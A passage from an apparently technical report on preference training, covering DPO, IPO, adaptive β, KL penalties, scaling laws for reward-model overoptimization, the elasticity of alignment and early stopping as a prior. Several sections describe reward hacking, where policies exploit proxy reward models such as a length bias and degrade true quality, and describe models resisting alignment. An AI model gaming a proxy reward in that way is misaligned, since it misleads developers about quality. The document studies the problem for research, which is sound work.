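Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Let Δ be the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the winner, y_w, and the loser, y_l:

Δ = ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

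The reward gap is then βΔ, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the winner a σ(βΔ) chance of being preferred, where σ is the logistic function. DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

−ln σ(βΔ)

If 70% of verdicts on a pair favour the warm answer, the loss is lowest when βΔ = ln(7/3), which gives the same policy as before. Because the loss is an average, copying every pair a hundred times wouldn't move its minimum.

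When all the verdicts on a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimizes it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the best policy then never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it has a maximum. Going from an even split to never giving the brisk answer produces a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and an unlimited reward gap outweighs that at any β. The KL penalty in the opposite direction has no maximum. In the imitation example, a prior worth 20 responses would limit the policy to 57% warm even though all three examples were warm.

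Small datasets often produce unanimous pairs. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and five raters 33% of the time. With a single rater, as in the tone dataset, every pair is unanimous, and in this example the rater will choose the less popular answer one time in five.

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is less exposed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models trained on such verdicts underfit in practice, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this accidental protection. Shared parameters still limit DPO to some extent, and Chen and colleagues found that it failed to reverse many of the pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows toward infinity, but a real training run stops well short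 of that.

A different penalty could help. *Reinforcement Learning* points to work that replaces KL with the χ² divergence and proves the resulting algorithm robust to overoptimization. The χ² penalty grows much faster for responses that the reference model rarely gives. Moving all the probability to a response with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000 produces a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a χ² divergence of 999. If two answers start out equally likely, however, moving all the probability to one of them produces a χ² divergence of only 1, so an unlimited reward gap would still outweigh the penalty.

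Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues changed the reward instead. They showed that DPO and standard reinforcement learning both maximise the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1. For each pair, its loss is

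(Δ − 1/(2β))²

The loss now has a finite target. With an evenly split reference model and unanimous verdicts, the policy ends up warm 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1. If 70% of the verdicts favour warmth, the figures are 55% and 88%. (From RLHF to Direct Alignment writes the loss with a target of 1/β, twice as large, so even within IPO a given β can have two meanings.)

IPO still has no sample size in it. Three wins out of three and 300 out of 300 lead to the same policy.

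Papers also disagree about how much IPO restrains the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) argues that the squared loss keeps the policy's log-ratios close to the reference model's, whereas minimizing the DPO loss does not. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between the two responses. Both responses can therefore lose probability equally without changing the loss, much as in the failure that Razin and colleagues found with DPO. The objection seems right, since IPO's loss depends on the policy only through Δ.

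### Letting β change during training

A fixed β doesn't determine how far a model moves. Ziegler and colleagues trained models with the same β and different random seeds and sometimes got quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. At each update, the controller calculates the difference between the current KL and the target as a fraction of the target, limits that fraction to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies it by 0.1 to get the proportional change in β. β can therefore change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

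In one test they aimed for 8 nats with a 124-million-parameter model that wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts. A policy that produced only the best 1 in 3,000 of the reference model's outputs would also have moved 8 nats. Their main experiments on style used a larger model and 5,000 comparisons, in each of which a person chose the best of four continuations. Raters preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

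PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, a ready-made version, lowers the coefficient, β, whenever the observed KL is below the target, so the policy is pushed to reach the target rather than just stay under it. If raters are nearly indifferent and the fitted rewards are mostly noise, the policy moves little at first, and the controller keeps lowering β until the policy has moved the full 8 nats towards the noise. The penalty therefore weakens when the evidence is weak, whereas a prior would keep the policy closer to where it started.

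Later methods adjust β according to the pairs themselves. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, began with an experiment on the Anthropic HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. When the two responses were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. When the losing response was much worse, a higher β helped. They concluded that close pairs deserve a low β and easy pairs a high one, and they set it for each batch:

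β = [1 + α × (M − M₀)] × β₀

M is the batch's average reward gap as measured by the policy itself (βΔ in the notation above, at the baseline β₀), M₀ is a running average of that gap, and α controls the size of the adjustment. The method also randomly drops 20% of the pairs in each batch, with outliers more likely to be dropped. The full method raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4, from 51.5% to 57.1%. Adjusting β without the filtering raised it to 55.2%.

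Wu and colleagues also tried a separate β for every pair. On a mixture in which 40% of pairs had a large quality gap, this method won only 17% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary DPO and 35% for the per-batch method. They attribute this to outliers, which can receive extreme coefficients when each pair has its own β.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, made per-pair adjustment work with a different rule, called ε-DPO. For each pair, they estimate how strongly the model would separate winner from loser if it had trained with a slightly lower or slightly higher β. This takes little compute because they extrapolate from the outputs of the reference model and the current policy. If a lower β would separate the pair better, they divide β by 1 + ε for that pair. If a higher β would, they divide it by 1 − ε. If the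 separation doesn't consistently rise or fall with β, they leave β unchanged. The average of these per-pair values becomes the starting β for the next batch.

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On this benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted score of 46.4% with ε-DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO and 40.3% with DPO, but Lee and colleagues took the β-DPO and DPO figures from earlier reports instead of rerunning those methods. DPO and ε-DPO scored the same on MT-Bench, another chatbot test.

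β-DPO and ε-DPO both beat ordinary DPO, even though they adjust the coefficient in opposite ways. β-DPO gives a higher coefficient to pairs that the policy already separates widely, while ε-DPO tends to give a higher one to pairs that confuse the policy.

*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets the coefficients before training begins. Three language models rate, from 0 to 1, how large the difference is between the two responses and how confident they are that the label is right. The product of the two ratings determines β, which ranges from 0.03 to 0.3. A serious factual error might get 0.9 on both ratings and a β of 0.25, while a debatable difference in style might get 0.2 for size, 0.5 for confidence and a β of 0.06.

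He and colleagues annotated 59,960 pairs this way and compared the results with ordinary DPO at the best of three fixed coefficients. On AlpacaEval 2, the method scored 1.07 and 0.10 points higher than DPO with two models, and 0.61 and 1.34 points lower with the other two. The comparison also favored the method, because they picked the best combination of annotators and prompts for each model using the same benchmark. Their default combination scored lower than tuned DPO on all three models tested. So the method's clearest benefit is that it avoids a search for β, but it requires several rounds of annotation by language models.

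### One coefficient with two jobs

He and colleagues describe a larger β as a stronger update, and Wu and colleagues describe it as a more cautious one. Both descriptions have something to them, and Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains why. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is

−β × σ(−βΔ)

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the slope has size β/2, so a larger β pushes harder at first. But a larger β also makes the slope shrink sooner as Δ grows, so with unlimited training a smaller β would move the policy further.

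A coefficient of 0.3 pushes the model harder than 0.1 until Δ reaches 6.9, after which 0.1 pushes harder. If two answers start out equally likely, a Δ of 6.9 gives the preferred one 99.9% of their combined probability. In answers hundreds of tokens long, the same Δ takes only a small change in each token's probability. Which effect dominates depends on the length of the responses and of the training run, and a run on 500 pairs is usually short.

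Kruzhilov models the end of training with a threshold τ, below which the slope is too small to matter. If β is less than 2τ, the slope starts below the threshold and the model hardly moves. Above 2τ, the distance the model moves increases until β is about 4.6τ, then declines. In experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and plain gradient descent, the fitted τ was about 0.0006, so the peak is near β = 0.003. The final KL divergence fell from 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 to 0.54 at β = 0.01, as the usual account predicts, but at still smaller values of β the model stayed close to the reference. Optimizers that rescale their steps, such as AdamW, hide much of this effect, though it reappears when β is very small.

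The training loss doesn't show how far a model has moved from the reference. Kruzhilov compared two runs, one with half the β and twice the learning rate of the other. Their loss curves were almost identical, but one model moved about three times as far from the reference in KL, and the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant. This leaves the optimum unchanged, but β no longer affects the size of the first steps, so the learning rate alone can control speed. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that this produces better models, and a comparison over eight random seeds found no significant difference. The experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters and trained only low-rank adapters.

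The same analysis shows that DPO's β is the weight of the KL penalty divided by a noise scale for the annotators, and that the preference data can't separate the two. Noisier annotators or a weaker penalty would each mean a smaller β. Neither quantity depends on the number of comparisons.

### The values researchers use

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues ran the broadest sensitivity tests in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026, first posted in 2025). They compared eight methods, including DPO and IPO, using at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, have no reference model and originally had no β. Adding a coefficient in the same position and tuning it raised their AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3.5 and 8.3 points with Llama 3.1 8B. On a simpler summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains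 were 7 and 43 points. Since these methods have no KL penalty to weight, the gains fit Kruzhilov's view that β acts largely as a scale for the loss.

After tuning, all eight methods won between 87% and 93% of comparisons on the summarisation task. On harder tasks with larger models, methods that compare the two responses did better than methods that score each one separately, but the choice within each group mattered less. IPO trailed DPO by 5 to 6 points in the comparison that Lee and colleagues cite, but it had the best length-adjusted score with one of the models that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned. These results don't test IPO on a small dataset, where its advantage should be greatest, because the instruction-following experiments used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs.

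A developer with 500 pairs can't easily copy this procedure. Testing six coefficients at four learning rates takes 24 runs. A win rate measured on 100 held-out comparisons has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the run with the highest win rate would quite possibly have come first by chance.

Wu and colleagues call 0.1 the typical KL coefficient for DPO. Lee and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 0.5, He and colleagues chose their fixed coefficient from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and Kruzhilov used values from 0.0005 to 0.3. The table gives the share of warm answers that perfect training would produce at several coefficients, for two answers that the reference model gives equally often.

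| β | DPO, 70% prefer warm | DPO, unanimous | IPO, 70% prefer warm | IPO, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 55% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 100% | 88% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 100% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With the KL coefficient at its typical value of 0.1, perfect DPO training would make the assistant warm practically every time, whether the 70% came from ten verdicts or a thousand. Models trained with that value usually stay much closer to their reference than that, so something other than the penalty, such as the limited number of training steps, must account for much of the restraint.

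## How the amount of data limits useful movement

A developer who could set the KL divergence exactly would still have to work out how far the policy can move before overoptimization sets in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this limit in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work on the question starts from their results.

### A reward model in place of people

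Measuring true quality at many distances from the reference model would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used up to 90,000 to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

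The experiments used two optimization methods. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged, generates n responses to a prompt, and selects the one with the highest proxy score. This selection also moves the output distribution away from the reference model's, by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000.

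With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, though. From 30,000 candidates, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, the correct answer.

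Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian with equal variance. A response that leads by 2 on the proxy then leads by 1 in gold on average, so the gold gain is smaller than the proxy gain but never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the comparison data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

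### The best distance

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold score well if d, the distance, is the square root of the KL divergence. With R as the gain over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score, the formulas are

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both constants vary with the method and with the proxy's size and training data.

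The best distance d is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the best d is a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × ln d − b, so the best d is exp(a/b − 1) and the gain there is b times that distance.

With a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, which are illustrative rather than fitted values, the best distance is exp(1.5), or 4.48. This is a KL divergence of 20 nats, and the gain there is 1.79. At twice that distance, 80 nats, the gain falls to 1.10, and at 148 nats it is zero. If a worse reward model raises b by 25%, to 0.5, the best KL divergence drops by nearly two thirds, to 7.4 nats, and the best gain drops to 1.36. A developer who didn't know this and still went to 20 nats would get a gain of 1.12.

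Best-of-n is similar. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best distance is 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. If b rises to 0.25, the best distance falls to 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small movements, which may be all that a developer with 500 comparisons wants to make.

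"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes, but it suggests that the limit comes from the reward model rather than the policy's capability.

### Below 2,000 comparisons

More data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Surprisingly, with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved very little.

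Gao and colleagues suspected at first that the small datasets gave too few training steps, so they trained on the same comparisons four times. Always guessing 50% gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as four passes over 2,000, lowered it to 0.655. The gold score didn't change with four passes, but it was substantially better with four times the data.

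Taken at face value, this is a problem for the tone dataset. Its 500 comparisons give a good estimate of the overall preference, but a reward model also has to recognise warmth in responses that nobody has judged, which is much harder.

Larger proxies improved faster once past the threshold, but they didn't reach it much sooner. Gao and colleagues report that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this, so it may be specific to their setup. They also found that a and b varied less regularly with the amount of data than with the proxy's size. Their formulas give the best distance once a and b are known, but there is no simple rule for estimating them from the number of comparisons.

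### What the KL penalty did

The reinforcement learning runs described so far had a KL penalty coefficient of zero. Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient in a separate set of runs, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. A heavier penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, much like stopping training sooner.

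This result weakens the case for the KL penalty, the most popular restraint in preference training. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default ones. Their runs without a penalty were also still restrained, because their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they say they don't know why.

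KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the last one ended, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

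Some of that movement has nothing to do with quality. Suppose an assistant opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always say "Certainly". That harmless change moves the model by 0.69 nats, while raising the chance of a dangerous dosage error from 0.1% to 5% moves it by only 0.15 nats. So a limit of 20 nats that worked well for one method may not suit another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against movement in nats, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

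### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

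For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a low β, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at the largest size.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't establish which equation describes it. A quarter of a pass is still about 23,000 pairs, so these runs don't show that training on 500 pairs would move a model past its peak.

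For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the model ranked pairs was closely related to the win rate, so neither could be relied on to show that the model was getting worse. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a small example. One prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory judgments, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when training leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, a policy that splits evenly between them reaches this minimum. So does a policy that almost always gives C, which nobody has judged, as long as it gives A and B equally often the rest of the time. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible responses, so an enormous number of policies fit the judgments equally well, and some of them are terrible.

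Since then, researchers have tried to make DPO more cautious about such responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several small adapters on separate parts of the preference data and combines them pessimistically. The guarantee covers only an idealised setting with a separate probability for every response. Splitting a small dataset also leaves each adapter with little data. For example, 500 pairs split five ways gives each adapter 100.

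### What ten times the data buys

Gao and colleagues left open how the best distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an answer. They assume that the true rewards of responses follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m responses, for large m, then beats the average by about σ × √(2 ln m). Moving K nats from the reference model is roughly like choosing the best of e^K responses, so the gain can't exceed σ × √(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about any others. If p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a new prompt, the full limit is

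gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. With p = 1, that happens at 6.9 nats for 500 comparisons and 9.2 nats for 5,000, so ten times the data raises the limit on the gain by only 15%. With p = 0.01, the two figures are 2.4 and 4.6 nats. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen dataset can achieve a gain of the same general form, but with √(2M) in place of 2M inside the logarithm. For 500 comparisons and p = 1, that would put the turning point at 3.5 nats. A developer can't look up p, so the formula is more useful for showing how slowly the limit grows than for calculating a specific value.

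The experiment testing this growth used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs each and was added whole prompts at a time, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered just two prompts. For each proxy, the experiment measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment couldn't really distinguish it from √(ln M) for this proxy. √(ln M) fit better for the two larger proxies.

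Each tenfold increase in data brings a modest improvement, in a setting that was favorable in some ways. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. Their labels came from a model, and they didn't train a policy but only selected or reweighted responses from the reference model.

Results from human preference data are less consistent. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, using votes to decide which answer in each pair was better. With more data, performance improved steadily on tests with deliberately flawed responses. It also improved on tests with objectively correct answers, though consistently only for the largest model. On tests of subjective preference, which are the closest to the tone case, more data brought no clear improvement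 at any model size. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because forum voters and the tests' annotators have partly different preferences, such as for shorter or longer answers.

They then fine-tuned models on three ordinary preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Without the forum training, the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with human choices on 63.3%, 63.2% and 66.2% of pairs in one test, a gain of about 3 points from over 100 times the data. On a test of harmlessness, the score fell from 72.7% with the smallest dataset to 62.9% with the largest. These figures show that more data doesn't guarantee a better score, but they can't isolate the effect of quantity because the datasets also differ in content.

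In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets scored 68.9 on average, while one trained on a single mixture scored 69.4. What the pairs cover seems to matter as much as how many there are. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that a reward model generalises well when its training comparisons connect to the kind of responses in the test and when it learns large reward differences. Reward models trained on safety datasets did poorly on general instructions for this reason. Richer labels can also reduce the number of pairs needed. A method in *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between annotators to estimate the strength of each preference, and matched an ordinary reward model with about 30% fewer pairs. Response times, which are cheaper to collect, didn't help.

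Comparisons of the policy's own new responses should be especially useful, because they cover the region it has moved into. Under Gao's formula, splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × ln k to the final gain if a and b stayed the same in every round. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

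### Does the threshold still hold?

Gao's proxies were GPT-3 models with at most 3 billion parameters, and most were far smaller. Today's reward models start from much stronger models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models to judge short stories, with a trained 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, allowed to reason before answering, agreed with the gold judge 60% of the time before it was trained on any comparisons. That is better than chance, so a data threshold for beating chance makes little sense for such a model.

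The results of Aouad and colleagues also count against a sharp threshold. They spaced their ten models evenly in √(ln M) between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so about three of the ten had 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If those three had all been equally useless, a straight line would have fitted the smallest proxy's results noticeably worse than it did. With realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, the fit was looser, and a flat start could go unnoticed.

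Earlier preference training further reduces the amount of data needed. After the forum training in *WorldPM*, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.6% on a test of misleading responses with just 7,000 pairs. Without the forum training, it scored 78.9% with those pairs and 83.4% with 800,000. On human choices, however, the 7,000 pairs still did worse than the 800,000. Other methods need even fewer examples. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) builds a judge by steering a model's internal activations with a handful of labelled examples and no training. *GFRIEND* (2025) uses generated reasoning to expand a small preference dataset, and reports results comparable to training on a large one.

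The figure of 2,000 therefore seems specific to Gao's models and setup rather than a general minimum. The current minimum is unknown, because none of these experiments directly tests whether a few hundred human labels are enough for a subtle quality like tone.

Passing the threshold isn't enough, either. Wang and colleagues found that their reward models learned about length first. Early in the forum training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won and only 57% on pairs where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. A reward model trained on a small dataset may therefore have good overall accuracy because it has learned to prefer longer answers. If the warm answers in the tone dataset tend to be longer, a reward model trained on it will probably learn the same preference.

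Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges weren't always more useful for training policies, even with about 20,000 training pairs. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. In one run, a policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By then, the policy trained by a version of the same judge with no preference training was at 542. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Even so, a developer can't use the judge's accuracy alone to decide how far a policy can safely move.

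### The weight of earlier training

We can't infer a language model's pseudo-count from the size of its pretraining data, but that size may still affect how easily new data move the model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that a model retains what it learned from a dataset in proportion to the dataset's size.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. Imagine a model trained on a very large dataset (pretraining), a much smaller one (alignment) and a slight disturbance, such as a little further fine-tuning. As the disturbance grows, the model gets worse at encoding both of the others. The theorem says that the small dataset suffers faster, by a factor on the order of the ratio between their sizes. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs in series, where the stiffer spring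 stretches less:

size of dataset × change in KL divergence from that dataset ≈ the same for every dataset

If pretraining used a million times as much data as alignment, the effects of alignment would fade on the order of a million times as fast as those of pretraining. This property is called elasticity.

The theorem makes dataset size behave rather like a pseudo-count, but it rests on strong assumptions. It treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, with every example counting equally. Real fine-tuning comes last and has its own learning rate, and earlier sections showed how much such settings matter. The proof also assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns account for most of the text. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main theoretical limitation. The theorem also concerns averages over a whole dataset, and a model's average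 performance on trillions of tokens could stay almost the same while its manner with patients changed completely.

Their experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, not preference comparisons. In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. Training loss was lower for the later checkpoints trained on earlier outputs in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. Some of the differences were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

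In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. In further tests, the initial drop was faster in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). The pretraining range is narrow, and Ji and colleagues say they haven't tested the effect systematically across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

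If the effect is general, the strength of a model's prior depends on the direction of the change as well as on the question. A few hundred examples that push a model back towards its pretraining could change it more than thousands that push it away. The developer with 500 comparisons about tone would then need to know which of the assistant's habits came from pretraining and which, such as its caution about dosages, came from later, lighter training.

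## Early stopping and step size as a prior

Preference training usually ends long before the loss reaches its minimum. The developer chooses the number of steps and the learning rate, η, which scales each step. Together these limit how far the model can move from its starting weights. In a simple enough model, this limit works almost exactly like a Gaussian prior centred on those weights.

### One hundred steps on a quadratic

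Consider a single direction in the space of a model's weights. Training starts at w = 0, the optimum is at w*, and the loss is

½ × h × (w − w*)²

The curvature, h, measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the optimum. Gradient descent subtracts η times the slope at each step, which multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by 1 − ηh. After t steps, the weight has therefore covered this fraction of the distance:

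1 − (1 − ηh)^t

Now suppose the developer trains all the way to the minimum but adds a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision λ (precision is one divided by the variance). The prior adds ½λw² to the loss, and the new minimum lies at this fraction of the distance to w*:

h / (h + λ)

When h is small, the first fraction is about ηth and the second is about h/λ, so they match if λ = 1/(ηt). With η = 0.01 and t = 100, the matching prior has a precision of 1.

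| Curvature h | Covered by 100 steps | Allowed by a prior with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |

Both methods let the model move almost freely in directions where the curvature is high, which are the ones many examples bear on, and hold it nearly still where the curvature is low. Suppose the two answers differ in warmth in all 500 tone pairs, but differ in how bluntly they state a terminal diagnosis in only ten. The loss is an average over all the pairs, so if the differences are equally large, the curvature for bluntness is a fiftieth of that for warmth. A run that covers 90% of the distance on warmth then covers less than 5% on bluntness. This is sensible because ten pairs give a very noisy estimate of the best bluntness.

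But the filter depends on curvature, not on what the developer intended. If the warmer answers are also longer in all 500 pairs, the model can learn length as quickly as warmth. The same is true of any unwanted pattern present throughout the dataset, which is one reason to doubt that early stopping alone would prevent emergent misalignment.

### How close the match is

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves a bound on the difference between ridge regression, which is least squares with a Gaussian prior of this kind, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof assumes that training starts from zero and that the outcomes follow a linear model with uncorrelated noise of constant variance, but it assumes nothing about the input features.

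If the ridge penalty λ equals 1/(ηt), where η is the step size and t is the number of steps, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. This holds for every stopping time and every set of true coefficients. For predictions on new data, the same bound holds only on average, over true coefficients with no favoured direction. If each method also uses its best setting, the average error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, the best early-stopped model was 0.4% worse than the best ridge model.

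Ali and colleagues also showed that stopped gradient descent is the exact solution under a slightly different Gaussian prior, whose precision varies with the direction:

h / ((1 − ηh)^(−t) − 1)

In the example above, this gives about 1 for h = 0.01, 0.58 for h = 1 and 0.0003 for h = 10. The implied prior almost vanishes in the directions where the examples are most informative. An ordinary prior can't depend on the examples in this way, because we choose it before seeing them.

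Preference training uses a logistic loss instead of squared error, which makes early stopping more important. With more parameters than examples, the weights in logistic regression can grow without limit, just as unanimous verdicts push DPO's log-probability gap towards infinity. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that a suitably stopped run gives well-calibrated probabilities, while a run that continues to convergence has infinite excess loss. It also bounds the difference between the stopped solution and the one with an explicit Gaussian prior. The proof assumes that a logistic model generated the labels.

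### Stopping as approximate inference

*Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) offers another interpretation of stopping. Running the same training procedure from thousands of starting points drawn from a prior produces a distribution of points after each step, which serves as an approximation to the posterior. At first the distribution is broad and fits the data badly. With enough training it collapses around the optimum, which implies far more certainty than the data justify.

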